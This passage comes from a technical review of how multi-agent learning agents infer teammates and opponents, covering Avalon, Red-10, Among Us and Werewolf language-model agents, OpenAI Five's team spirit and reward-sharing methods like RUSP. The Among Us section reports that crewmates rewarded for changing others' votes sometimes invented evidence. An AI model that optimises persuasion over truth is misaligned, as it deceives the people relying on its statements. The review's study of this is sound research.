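| Fifth player | Joining four DeepRole agents | Joining four humans |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepRole** | 46.9 ± 0.6 | 60.0 ± 5.5 |
| **Human** | 38.8 ± 1.3 | 48.1 ± 1.2 |

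DeepRole did better than a human in both kinds of group, but the result with four humans comes from only 80 games. DeepRole was also lucky to be a Spy in 43 of those games, more than half, since only two players in five are Spies and Spies win more often. With the usual mix of roles, its win rate would have been about 57.8 per cent, which is still almost ten points above the human rate, but the difference is less than two standard errors.

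The results with four DeepRole agents come from thousands of games and are much more certain. However, a fifth DeepRole agent was playing with copies of itself, while the human had to work with silent partners whose style was unfamiliar. DeepRole sent no messages and ignored the chat, where human players do much of their accusing and defending, so its good results among humans came entirely from proposals, votes and missions.

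DeepRole's beliefs also help explain its defeats. When it played for the Resistance with four humans, the probability it assigned to the true pair of Spies rose quickly in games where three missions succeeded. In games where three missions failed, it often had not identified the Spies.

### Learning to identify teammates in Red-10

Han and colleagues' method, identity-detection reinforcement learning (IDRL), learns from labelled examples instead of calculating what each role would do. It has three parts:

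- A relation network estimates the probability that each co-player is a teammate. Han and colleagues call this probability the confidence.
- A danger network produces a single number, the risk, which is meant to show how dangerous a wrong identification would be.
- A set of policies, trained in advance, covers four patterns of teams: teammates sitting next to each other, teammates sitting opposite each other, one player against three, and all four players cooperating.

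The agent cooperates with a co-player if its confidence in that player exceeds the risk, and competes otherwise. These decisions select one of the four patterns, and the agent plays the policy for that pattern. The last pattern never occurs as an actual deal, but the agent uses it when it decides to cooperate with all three other players, as it often does early in a round.

The relation network trains on the true roles, with a target of 1 for a teammate and 0 for an opponent. Its inputs include the agent's hand and what each co-player has played so far. The danger network's target is t/T, where t is the current step and T is the length of the round. Both networks then train further on a combined objective that rewards high expected returns and penalises identification errors.

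The danger network's target is the fraction of the round that has passed, and doesn't depend on how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose a round lasts 50 steps and the agent's confidence in one co-player is 3/7, or about 0.43. If the risk matches its target, the agent cooperates with that player at step 20, when the risk is 0.4, and competes at step 25, when the risk is 0.5, even if it has learned nothing new about the player in between.

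A rule could instead weigh the gain from helping a teammate against the loss from helping an opponent. If the gain is 2 and the loss is 1, helping is worthwhile whenever the chance that the other player is a teammate is above 1/3, whether it is step 5 or step 45. Time still matters in Red-10, since late in a round an opponent may be one card from winning. But an opponent with one card left is more dangerous than one with six at the same point in the round. The further training could have taught the network some of this, although Han and colleagues describe the risk as rising over the course of a round, much as the network's target does.

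The danger network seems to contribute little. When they replaced it with a fixed threshold of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, the full method won between 53.4 and 54.7 per cent of games against the simplified version.

The full method beat every alternative in the overall comparison:

| Opposing method | IDRL's win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Mean-field reinforcement learning | 54.8 |
| Combinational Q-learning | 65.0 |
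| DouZero | 71.9 |
| IDRL's policy module without identification | 71.9 |
| Random legal moves | 72.1 |
| Hand-written rules | 85.2 |

DouZero is a strong program for Doudizhu, a related three-player card game in which everyone knows the sides. In Red-10, IDRL beat DouZero 71.9 per cent of the time, but it did almost exactly as well against random moves. By this measure, DouZero was hardly stronger than random play at that game, so the result gives little evidence about the value of identifying teammates.

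The comparison with IDRL's own policy module, meant to isolate the effect of identification, has the same problem. A competent card player that merely didn't know its teammates should have been harder to beat than random moves, but the module wasn't. Removing identification probably also left the agent without a sensible way to choose among its policies.

Mean-field learning is the most informative opponent because it was the strongest. It simplifies the game by having each agent respond to the average behaviour of the others instead of to each one separately. IDRL's advantage over it depended heavily on where the red tens were:

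| Pattern of teams | IDRL overall (%) | IDRL as Landlord (%) | Mean-field as Landlord (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teammates next to each other | 54.8 | 52.0 | 42.3 |
| Teammates opposite each other | 47.8 | 43.3 | 47.6 |
| One Landlord against three Peasants | 64.0 | 40.3 | 12.3 |

IDRL lost more often than it won when teammates sat opposite each other. Han and colleagues attribute its poor result as Landlord in this seating to the mean-field agents moving first. But when the two methods swapped sides, the mean-field agents did better as Landlords than IDRL had. Moving first explains the difference only if the mean-field agents still moved first after the swap.

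The largest gain came when one player held both red tens and was therefore the lone Landlord. The three Peasants had to discover that they were all on the same side, while the Landlord had no teammate to identify. IDRL's Peasants won 87.7 per cent of these games.

The relation network also learned a bias based on seating. When it had little evidence, its confidence that a player was a teammate tended to rise for the player who acted just before the agent and fall for the player who acted just after. The next player has to beat the agent's cards to play, which can look hostile even if that player is a teammate. Han and colleagues say that people make the same mistake.

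### When the roles themselves change

Nobody changes sides during a deal of Red-10, so Han and colleagues' experiments don't show how the relation network would respond if someone did.

An agent that assumes roles are fixed could be very slow to recognise that a co-player has changed sides. Suppose the agent starts with a one-third chance that a co-player is its teammate, and the co-player makes five moves that are each three times as likely to come from a teammate as from an opponent. The probability rises to just over 99 per cent. If the co-player then changes sides and makes five moves that are each three times as likely to come from an opponent, the probability only falls back to one third, because the agent treats the new moves as cancelling out the old ones rather than as clear evidence of a switch.

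An agent that allowed for players switching roles would give older moves less weight, or look for a point where behaviour changed. When roles were fixed, it would infer them less accurately, because it would discard evidence that was still valid. DeepRole would need an even larger change, because it rules out impossible assignments permanently, and a player who couldn't have been a Spy in the first mission might be one by the third.

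### Unfamiliar partners who are assumed to be friendly

Research on ad hoc teamwork also studies agents that meet strangers, but it assumes that the strangers are cooperative. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem by three assumptions: the agent has had no chance to coordinate with its teammates beforehand, it can't control how they behave, and everyone has a common objective. Teammates may also have their own goals, as long as these don't conflict with the common one. The standard example is a soccer match in which players join a team they have never practised with.

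Many methods for this problem use Bayes' rule much as a Red-10 player would. The designer gives the agent a list of "types", each describing one way of playing, and the agent updates the probability of each type as it watches a teammate. In soccer, the types might include a player who passes early and one who dribbles towards the goal. The agent infers how its teammate plays, not which side the teammate is on.

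This difference matters if a stranger turns out to be an opponent, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability that starts at zero. If every type on the list is friendly, an agent that sees a player repeatedly give the ball away can only conclude that the player is an unusual teammate.

Some newer methods relax other assumptions but still assume that the agent and its teammates share a goal. In *Open Ad Hoc Teamwork with Cooperative Game Theory*, for example, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) let teammates come and go during play, and the agent has to infer each one's type. Han and colleagues mention ConvCPD, a method that detects when a teammate changes type. It comes closer to handling a changing relationship, but the co-player is still a teammate after the change. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) likewise describes individual rewards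 in this field as never conflicting. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) criticises this restriction and argues that an agent should not assume everyone it meets is a potential collaborator.

*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adds unfamiliar opponents. Its method, MRDG, trains one agent alongside co-players with policies drawn at random from a growing pool. MRDG also converts the co-players' observations to the agent's point of view and stores them with the co-players' actions.

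Before the agent acts, it searches this memory for situations similar to its current observation and retrieves each co-player's most common action in those situations. It combines these actions with a code that identifies each co-player's position. A second network, called a hypernetwork, uses the result to generate the weights for the first two layers of the agent's policy network. The policy can therefore change from moment to moment without further training.

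The researchers trained MRDG on small battles on two maps in the video game StarCraft II. They tested it on a third map, where five soldiers face six and the teammates' and opponents' strategies are new to the agent. MRDG won 76 per cent of the battles, while three earlier methods won 58, 41 and 29 per cent. In tests based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, MRDG earned an average of 12.3, compared with 9.8 for the best alternative, and its reward fell to 6.65 without the hypernetwork. Its lead in a Stag Hunt, 14.6 ± 1.3 against 13.7 ± 2.2, was too small to be convincing. All these averages come from four training runs.

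MRDG adapts to unfamiliar behaviour, but the StarCraft tests don't require it to work out who is on its side, because the enemy is known from the start. The formal problem assumes that the agent is maximising a shared team reward and that its co-players follow fixed policies whatever it does. The memory search starts from the agent's current observation, so, unlike DeepRole, it doesn't accumulate evidence about a particular co-player.

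### Language models that talk about who is lying

DeepRole did not use conversation, which is central to many hidden-role games. Language models can take part in these conversations, and since 2025 several groups have trained them to do so. Talking gives agents more evidence about roles and lets them change one another's beliefs, truthfully or not.

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified version of the video game Among Us. Four crewmates carry out tasks in a small grid of rooms while one imposter tries to kill them. When someone finds a body, the survivors discuss what they have seen and vote on whom to eject. The imposter knows everyone's role, but each crewmate knows only their own.

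A reward for winning gives the model little information about whether a particular message helped. A crewmate might identify the imposter correctly and still lose because the others voted for someone else. The researchers therefore added separate training signals for listening and speaking. To train listening, they asked the crewmates between messages whom they would vote for, and trained the model to name the true imposter. The reward for speaking depended on how a message changed these answers:

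speaking reward = crewmates' total probability for the true imposter after the message − their total before it

Suppose three surviving crewmates assign probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to the true imposter. After one of them speaks, the probabilities rise to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. The total has risen from 0.9 to 1.5, so the speaker receives a reward of 0.6.

Crewmates trained with both the listening and speaking signals won about twice as often as those trained only on the game's own rewards. Most of the improvement came from the listening signal. The speaking reward depended on how much a message changed the others' minds, not on whether it was true, so crewmates sometimes invented evidence against the real imposter.

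Training all the crewmates together also sometimes taught them to stay silent during discussions and vote out anyone who spoke. This almost always worked at first because the imposter didn't know the convention, but it would have failed against an imposter who also kept quiet. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed, so the others had to work with a partner that would not adopt their convention.

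Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, that winning and losing were poor training signals. In Werewolf, the werewolves know one another and secretly kill a villager each night, and by day everyone discusses whom to vote out. One model reached a win rate of 88 per cent during training but ended at about 38 per cent. The Assassin in Avalon was an exception. Its win rate rose steadily when the model was trained on the final outcome alone, probably because that outcome depends so heavily on one guess at who Merlin is.

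Zhang and colleagues got better results by rewarding both correct beliefs about roles and messages that moved the group's votes in the intended direction. They trained all the players on the good side together and used the win rate only to check progress. The win rate rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 100 in six-player Werewolf, from about 10 per cent to 95–100 in the nine-player game, and from almost zero to 65–75 per cent in Avalon.

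The trained villagers also won between 72 and 96 of 100 games against each of nine models playing the werewolves. Their beliefs about roles were far from perfect, with F1 scores between 0.52 and 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both false accusations and missed werewolves. Since one policy controlled every villager, they may have won partly because they agreed with each other easily. A group that votes together can win with a moderately good guess, and even better-informed players may lose if they split their votes.

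*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of such agreement from a game with trained agents. One villager, the Seer, can check other players' roles. The other three villagers repeated most of the Seer's speech word for word, and all four voted out a werewolf. This convention uses the Seer's information efficiently if everyone follows it, but a human villager would not know to do so, and a werewolf could learn to imitate it.

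Accurate beliefs about roles help agents even without training. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) compares the same agents with and without an explicit record of their beliefs about roles. Over 200 matched games, adding the record raised the good side's win rate from 20.5 to 39 per cent. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) uses a separate probabilistic model to calculate these beliefs, while the language model interprets the conversation. This division resembles DeepRole's, but the evidence also includes speech.

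Persuasion alone can be harmful in Werewolf, because a villager who convinces others to suspect the wrong player helps the werewolves. When Zhang and colleagues prompted an untrained model, Qwen3-4B, to plan how to influence the other players, its win rate on the good side fell from 21 to 12 per cent. When they also asked it to keep track of the players' likely roles, the rate rose to 34 per cent.

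Hidden-role games are easier for the side whose members already know one another. In *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), an agent built on the small model Qwen3-8B played Avalon against GPT-5.4. It won 63.6 per cent of its games on the evil side, whose members know one another, but only 26.9 per cent on the good side. The overall rate of 39 per cent does not show this difference, so studies of hidden-role games need to report results for each side.

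Researchers also need to say whether the opponents could adapt. Sarkar and colleagues trained new imposters to defeat their crewmates, then retrained the crewmates in response. After several rounds, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51 and 56 per cent. Zhang and colleagues' rates of 72 to 96 per cent came from a different game and from opponents that had not trained against the villagers, so the results don't show which method is better. Training new werewolves against the finished villagers would show how much the villagers' success depends on opponents that haven't learned their habits.

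## Varying the relationship from game to game during training

In hidden-role games, the agents' beliefs change while the rewards stay the same. A designer can also change the rewards as the agents learn, either on a planned schedule or at random from one episode to the next. A schedule can make a fixed relationship easier to learn. Random changes give agents experience of many relationships, which gives them a reason to work out how to treat each co-player.

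### A schedule: team spirit in OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, learned under a schedule. Dota 2 has two teams of five heroes, and copies of one neural network controlled all the heroes on a team. Each hero earned rewards of its own, for example for collecting gold. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they mixed these with the team's average, using a number τ that they call "team spirit":

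training reward of a hero = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team's average reward

The team's average includes the hero's own reward, so the weights for a team of five are:

| Team spirit (τ) | Weight on own reward | Weight on each teammate's | Experience needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 1.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 |

The last column is a rough estimate of how much more play a hero needs before it can detect the effect of one of its own actions. It assumes that the five heroes' rewards vary independently and by equal amounts, and that the action affects only the hero's own reward. Under full sharing, the effect shrinks to a fifth while the teammates' rewards add noise, so the hero needs five times as much play.

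The designers ultimately wanted τ = 1 because the goal was the team's success. They started with a lower value to reduce gradient variance, the random variation in the updates the learning algorithm calculates from each batch of play. A hero that is still learning to fight gets clearer feedback if its reward doesn't go up whenever a teammate does something well.

The original system's team spirit rose from 0.3 to 1.0 over ten months of training. In a second run, called Rerun, it stayed at 0.3 for 13 days and then rose to 0.8 over a day or two. The plan was to continue to 1.0, but Rerun matched the original before that stage and later won over 98 per cent of its games against the original. The two runs differed in many other ways, so this doesn't show that 0.8 is better than 1.0.

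Berner and colleagues tested different team spirit values only in small early-training runs. They measured skill on a scale where random play scores 0 and the version that beat the champions scores 254. Heroes with no team spirit were the fastest to reach the lowest ratings, while those with a value of 0.5 were the fastest to reach 150 and 175. The best value rose as the agents improved, which fits the schedule. They hypothesized that full sharing would be best later in training but did not test this.

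The schedule changed the heroes' relationships less than the range of τ might suggest. The designers always subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward, so the two sides remained opponents. Teammates had a common interest even at τ = 0, because a win gave each of the five heroes a reward of 5.

A schedule can also interact with other changes to the game. Divine Rapier is a powerful item that its owner drops on dying, and a teammate or an enemy can then pick it up. The original system had no trouble with the item, which was introduced after team spirit had reached 1. When Berner and colleagues tried to reproduce the training with all the items available from the start, the Rapier triggered a decline in skill. They suspect that an item that can change hands makes individual rewards more variable, which would matter less when the whole team shares them.

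Early in the project, OpenAI also tried choosing team spirit at random for each game from a list of four values. The network received the current value as an input, and OpenAI hoped that a mixture of selfish and selfless games would encourage exploration. It dropped the idea because it didn't seem to help. This is weak evidence against random relationships in general, since the trial was brief and OpenAI Five only had to play in fixed teams.

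The attempt left 128 numbers in the network that had encoded the team spirit value and no longer served a purpose. Someone later discovered that setting them to zero made the system win about 55 per cent of its games against the unaltered version, though nobody could explain why. An input describing the relationship can evidently affect play even after the relationship has stopped varying.

### Random groups, random weights and noisy readings

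Baker made random relationships the centre of a method called randomised uncertain social preferences, or RUSP. The game's own rules and rewards stay as they are. At the start of every training episode, the program draws a new reward-sharing matrix in three steps:

- It divides the agents into groups. It lists the possible combinations of group sizes, including groups of one, and picks one of them with equal probability. Five agents have seven combinations, from a single group of five to five separate agents.
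- Within each group, it draws a number between 0 and 1 for the weight each agent puts on each member's reward, its own included. Weights between groups are zero.
- It divides each row by its total, so that every agent's weights add up to 1.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 form a group and agent 3 is alone. Agent 1 draws 0.6 for itself and 0.2 for agent 2, which become 0.75 and 0.25. Agent 2 draws 0.4 for agent 1 and 0.1 for itself:

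| | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward | Agent 3's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1's weights** | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Agent 2's weights** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Agent 3's weights** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In one episode, agent 2 benefits four times as much from agent 1's reward as from its own, but in the next, each agent may benefit only from its own reward.

The agents train on these true weights but don't see them directly. Each agent receives its own reading of every entry in the matrix, with random noise added, and the noise level of that reading. The program draws the noise levels separately for each agent and each entry, between 0 and a maximum, σmax. For example, agent 1 might receive a reading of 0.27 for its weight on agent 2, with a low noise level, while agent 2 receives −0.4 for the same entry, with a noise level so high that the reading is nearly worthless.

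Only the critic sees the true matrix and everyone's readings, and the agents don't need it after training. For testing, Baker removed both the sharing and the noise, so each agent was entirely selfish and had exact readings showing this. Any cooperation in the tests therefore took place in the original game with the original rewards.

### Why uncertainty should make agents react

Baker motivates the noise with the example of a team that has to carry out a task drawn at random. If every member knows the task, each can do its part without watching the others, but if only one knows it, the rest have to follow that member's lead. Similarly, an agent that can't tell whether a co-player is a friend or a foe has to go by how the co-player behaves.

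In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, this could produce something like tit-for-tat. With the payoffs from earlier, an agent does better to cooperate in a single round when its weight on its co-player's reward is above 1/3. Two agents are in the same group in half of the episodes, and an agent's average weight on a fellow group member is 1/2. If its reading is uninformative, its expected weight is therefore 1/4, and it does better to defect.

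Now suppose that the co-player knows its own weight and cooperates whenever that weight is above one third. It then cooperates only when the two agents share a group, and in that case three quarters of the time. If the co-player cooperates, the uncertain agent's expected weight therefore rises to 1/2, and it should cooperate too. If the co-player defects, the chance that they share a group falls to one fifth and the expected weight to 1/10, so the agent should defect. These figures assume that the program draws the two agents' weights independently. The agent does best by copying its co-player, although its reward has no term for reciprocity.

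Once some agents copy their co-players, selfish agents also have a reason to cooperate, because defecting would lose them the co-player's cooperation in later rounds. This may be why cooperation survives after the noise is gone. In the tests, an agent knows it is selfish but doesn't know how noisy the co-player's readings are, so it can't rule out that the co-player is watching its moves.

The argument also suggests why hard teams, whose members share everything equally, could be a problem. In a hard team of two, each agent has a weight of 1/2 and should always cooperate. Outside a team, an agent should defect whenever its co-player isn't reacting to its moves. If both agents know which case they are in, neither can learn anything useful about their relationship from the other's moves.

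### Reciprocity and reputation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Baker first trained pairs of agents on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with ten independent runs for each setting. Agents saw both players' previous moves but not how long the episode would last. The tests had ten rounds.

The selfish agents always defected, but agents trained with RUSP learned to cooperate with copies of themselves, and did so in fewer training steps when σmax was higher. These agents might still have cooperated regardless of how their partner behaved, so Baker also paired each one with a policy that always cooperated and with one that always defected. The RUSP agents defected more often against the defector than against the cooperator.

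The agents were not simply choosing the best reply to these two partners. Against a partner that always cooperates, each act of cooperation lowers a selfish agent's reward by 2. Holding back from defecting makes sense only for an agent whose training partners might have retaliated.

Further runs removed parts of the method one at a time:

- With hard teams and no noise, reciprocity never appeared, even though the program still drew new teams for every episode. It appeared sooner with softer weights and with more noise. The bar for calling a policy reciprocal was low: one extra defection in ten rounds against the defector.
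- When both agents received the same readings with the same noise, they always defected. A co-player with identical information has nothing to reveal through its moves.
- When the readings differed but the noise levels were the same, the agents cooperated with each other but often went on cooperating with a partner that always defected.
- Each agent normally had a one-in-ten chance of playing with an earlier version of its policy. Without these earlier versions, reciprocity was much less stable.

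Noise alone is therefore not enough. The agents need different information, and reciprocity is strongest when some of them know more than others.

A second experiment tested whether agents would judge a co-player by how it had treated another agent. In each round, the program picked two of three agents at random to play while the third watched. Each agent had a label of 16 random numbers, new in every episode, so that the others could recognise it.

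In one test, the trained agent watched two other agents play each other until the last round, when it played against one that had always cooperated or always defected. RUSP agents defected more often against the defector. Selfish agents and agents trained without noise never learned this distinction.

In the other, harder test, an agent first played a few rounds with another RUSP agent, then watched that partner play against an agent that always defected, and finally met both. Ideally, it would cooperate with its old partner and defect against the defector. In some training runs it cooperated with the old partner up to 60 per cent more often, but this was far from consistent. Only agents trained with noise and many earlier policy versions showed any sign of tracking reputations in this test.

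All of these experiments used weights of zero or more. Baker later tried negative weights, under which an agent gains from another's loss, and mentions that reputation emerged much more stably. Baker also mentions that agents generally did better in tests if they received accurate readings labelled as very noisy, but gives no figures for either finding. The second finding would fit the explanation above, because an agent that treats its information as unreliable has more reason to watch its co-player. This finding also means a test result can depend on the noise level the tester enters.

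### Forming teams in Prisoner's Buddy and Oasis

In the next two games, agents must choose whom to cooperate with. In Prisoner's Buddy, each of five agents picks another agent or sits out the round. Two agents that pick each other get 2 each. An agent whose choice isn't returned loses 2, while the agent it picked gains 1. Sitting out is worth 0. Before each scored round, the agents have four unscored steps in which they can signal their choices.

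The best outcome for the group is two pairs, with the fifth agent sitting out. But an agent can gain by betraying its partner. If Alice leaves Bob for Eve, and Eve picks her in return, Alice gets 2 from the new pair and another 1 because Bob still picks her. She earns 3 instead of 2, and Bob loses 2.

Selfish agents formed no teams and earned nothing. RUSP agents split into pairs, most of which lasted nearly the whole episode. More noise in training made the pairs more stable.

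The way Baker draws the groups partly explains this result. One of the seven combinations for five agents is two pairs and a single agent, the pattern that works best here, so the agents trained under it in about one episode in seven. When the program instead drew a weight between every two agents, without dividing them into groups, the teams were less stable. In the tests, though, no two agents shared rewards, so the agents had to settle who would pair with whom through their behaviour.

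Oasis is a more complex game that simulates physical movement. Each of three agents earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive. Each loses a point of health per step and can regain health at a single food source, which supplies between 2.1 and 2.7 points per step, enough for two agents but not for three. Agents can also attack one another. An agent that dies loses 100 in reward and spends 100 steps out of play, so dying reduces its total reward by about 200.

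Two agents can secure the food by driving off the third. But if one of them gets hurt in the fight, the other may do better in the short run by siding with the third agent when it returns at full health.

Selfish agents died often, and the deaths were spread about equally among all three. RUSP agents died less often and earned more. In runs with σmax up to 1, one agent accounted for as many as 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode, which suggests that the other two were keeping it away from the food. We can't tell from death counts whether those two were deliberately sparing each other or each guarding the food for itself. Either way, the average reward was higher but the excluded agent was worse off.

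The results in Oasis were preliminary, and learning was slow. The agents needed many training iterations before they showed signs of teaming up, and a thousand iterations took about 3.8 million episodes. Agents in a fixed team of two against one controlled the food consistently and earned more than the RUSP agents, so better play was possible. If a designer already knows which two agents should work together, fixing the team is the better choice.

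The method also did not test relationships that change during an episode. The program drew a new matrix for each episode and then kept it fixed, so, as in Red-10, the agents never had to notice a co-player changing sides.

### When uncertainty makes no difference or does harm

Baker also tried RUSP in Harvest and Cleanup, the games with regrowing apples and a polluted river. Selfish agents again did badly, and RUSP agents reached group rewards similar to those of earlier methods. But noise was unimportant in both games, since random weights that the agents could observe exactly were enough.

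So noise can't explain that success. The tests in these two games measured only the group's total reward, not whether the agents would have stopped cleaning if a co-player never cleaned, so the evidence for reciprocity comes from the much simpler games.

Uncertainty can even reduce cooperation. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) trained agents on a game whose payoffs ranged from competitive to cooperative. Two players have four coins each and either contribute or keep them. The program multiplies the contributions by a factor f and splits the result equally.

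A contributed coin returns f/2 to its owner, so contributing is in a player's own interest only if f is above 2. The two players together gain whenever f is above 1, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when f is between 1 and 2. The agents saw f with random noise added, so a player might read 1.8 when the true value was 2.4 and keep coins that it should have contributed.

Noise lowered cooperation both in the dilemmas and in games where contributing was best for everyone. These results probably differ from Baker's because encounters were infrequent. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can correct a bad reading by watching the same co-player for several rounds, but Orzan and colleagues' agents had little opportunity to do so. Cooperation recovered when each agent could see whether its co-player had a good or bad reputation and a suitable rule determined how agents earned their reputations.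 Designers who add noise should therefore make sure that agents can react to their co-players' behaviour or a record of it.

### Populations whose preferences differ but stay fixed

Another way to give agents varied experience is to let each one keep the same preferences throughout training and to vary whom it meets. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, did this with social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. They express it as an angle:

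observed angle = arctan(average reward of the others ÷ own reward)

An agent that gets 6 while the others average 2 observes an angle of about 18°. An equal division gives 45°, and 90° means that only the others get anything. Each agent has a target angle, and its training reward falls as the observed angle moves away from the target:

training reward = own reward − w × |target angle − observed angle|

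This penalty differs from a reward-sharing matrix because it depends on the ratio between rewards, so it stays the same if everyone's reward doubles. Taken literally, the formula also makes an agent with a target of 0° more than selfish, since its penalty grows when the others do better relative to it.

The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, with five playing in each episode, on Cleanup and on HarvestPatch, where apple patches die once they are bare. In some populations, all the agents had the same target. In others, the targets varied around an average, with a standard deviation between about 6° and 11°. The table shows the group's total reward, with equality in brackets on a scale where 1 means that all agents earn the same:

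| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All at 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| All at 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

When all the agents were altruists, most worked for the others while a few collected nearly all the reward. Mixed populations with an average of 75° shared the reward more evenly, and in Cleanup they earned over three times as much.

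McKee and colleagues attribute the advantage to diversity, but they tested no population with every agent at 75°, so the better results may come from a high target short of complete altruism, with or without variation. When mixed and uniform populations had the same average target, 45°, the mixed ones did only slightly better, and the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets went with somewhat higher median rewards in HarvestPatch when the average target was high, but had no clear effect in Cleanup.

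An agent in such a population learns one set of preferences, whereas a RUSP agent learns a single policy that takes the relationship as an input. A researcher can therefore turn off reward sharing after training and see how the agent behaves without it.

Training with varied co-players also doesn't automatically produce reciprocity. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) trained agents with target orientations from slightly competitive (−15°) to strongly prosocial (75°), froze them, and then trained a selfish newcomer against them. They used versions of three dilemmas in which players move around collecting resources that stand for cooperation or defection.

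In the Stag Hunt, the newcomer learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In Chicken, it learned to defect against cooperators and cooperate with defectors, which is the best reply in that game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it always defected, which was the best reply because each frozen agent either cooperated or defected regardless of what the newcomer did.

The newcomer's training also helped it little with unfamiliar partners. It scored 0.88 in the Stag Hunt on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.86 for a newcomer trained against selfish agents. It scored lower than that newcomer in Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Reciprocity in the Prisoner's Dilemma requires some co-players that react to what an agent does. RUSP's uncertainty can produce such co-players without a designer writing them.

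### Work since 2020

Nobody appears to have repeated Baker's experiments or scaled up the full method in 2025 or 2026, although a small replication could have gone unnoticed. The evidence still comes mainly from one set of experiments with small groups.

Some driving simulators use parts of this idea. In *TerraTransfer++* (2026), one policy controls every vehicle, and the program draws new reward weights for each vehicle in each episode and gives them to the policy as an input. *TerraZero* (2026) randomizes rewards in this way so that copies of one network don't all drive alike. But the weights in *TerraTransfer++* apply to a vehicle's own collisions, comfort and speed, so they change the balance among these goals without making other vehicles' rewards part of its own.

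Varying the weights doesn't guarantee varied behaviour. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) compared vehicles' behaviour with their weights. Vehicles with a very low penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but increasing the penalty beyond 0.25 made no further difference. Reward sharing can have the same problem. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, weights of 0.4 and 0.9 on the co-player's reward both lead to cooperation, so a wide range of weights may produce only two kinds of behaviour.

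Other recent studies adjust social preferences without drawing them at random. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* used population-based training, which tunes settings while agents learn, to adjust how much agents cared about different kinds of neighbours in a network. The tuned mixture earned the group more than any single preference did. The weights changed during training but were not redrawn for each episode, so the method is closer to OpenAI Five's schedule than to RUSP.

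All these forms of reward sharing use every agent's reward during training, which is easy to get in a simulator but unlikely to be shared between, say, cars from different manufacturers. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) avoids this requirement by having each agent learn a model of its own reward and apply it to what it observes happening to the others. In Cleanup and in Escape Room, where some agents must pull a lever at a penalty to themselves so that others can leave, the best of these agents did as well as agents that saw the true rewards. In Commons Harvest, they earned less as a group than agents that saw the true rewards.

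Mohamed and colleagues also let the relationship depend on past episodes. Each agent kept a running record of everyone's estimated earnings, and its own gains counted for less if it had been ahead. In Escape Room, the agents then took turns at the lever, so the same agents didn't take the penalty every time.

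## Learning to respond to how the other agent behaves

An agent can also keep the same rewards and change how it treats a co-player based on what that co-player does. Tit-for-tat does this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it needs an action labelled "defect" to copy. In a game like Gathering, an agent has to work out from its co-player's movements whether the co-player is cooperating, and know how to cooperate or retaliate in response. Some designers prepare both behaviours and a rule for switching between them. Others supply only a model of how co-players learn, or leave almost everything to training.

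### Two prepared policies and a switch

In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) adapted tit-for-tat to games whose actions are not labelled as cooperation or defection. They trained agents in self-play once on each agent's own reward, which produced a defecting policy, and once on the sum of both rewards, which produced a cooperative one. During play, the agent starts with the cooperative policy and tracks how much its co-player has gained by departing from it.

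To update the account, the agent simulates the rest of the game many times. In half of the simulations, the co-player takes the action it actually took, and in the other half it takes the action the cooperative policy would have chosen. Both players then continue cooperatively. The agent adds the difference in the co-player's average reward between the two sets of simulations to the account. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for just long enough that the co-player loses more than it gained, and then cooperates again.

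With the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, a co-player that defects against a cooperator gets 4 instead of 2. Each subsequent round of mutual defection gives it 2 less than mutual cooperation would. One round of punishment would only cancel the gain, so the agent defects for two rounds.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the method in two games. In Coins, two agents move around a grid and earn 1 for any coin they pick up, but an agent loses 2 whenever the other takes a coin of its colour. The second game was a version of Pong in which scoring earns 1 and the other player loses 2, so the players do best together if nobody ever scores. These are the results for Coins:

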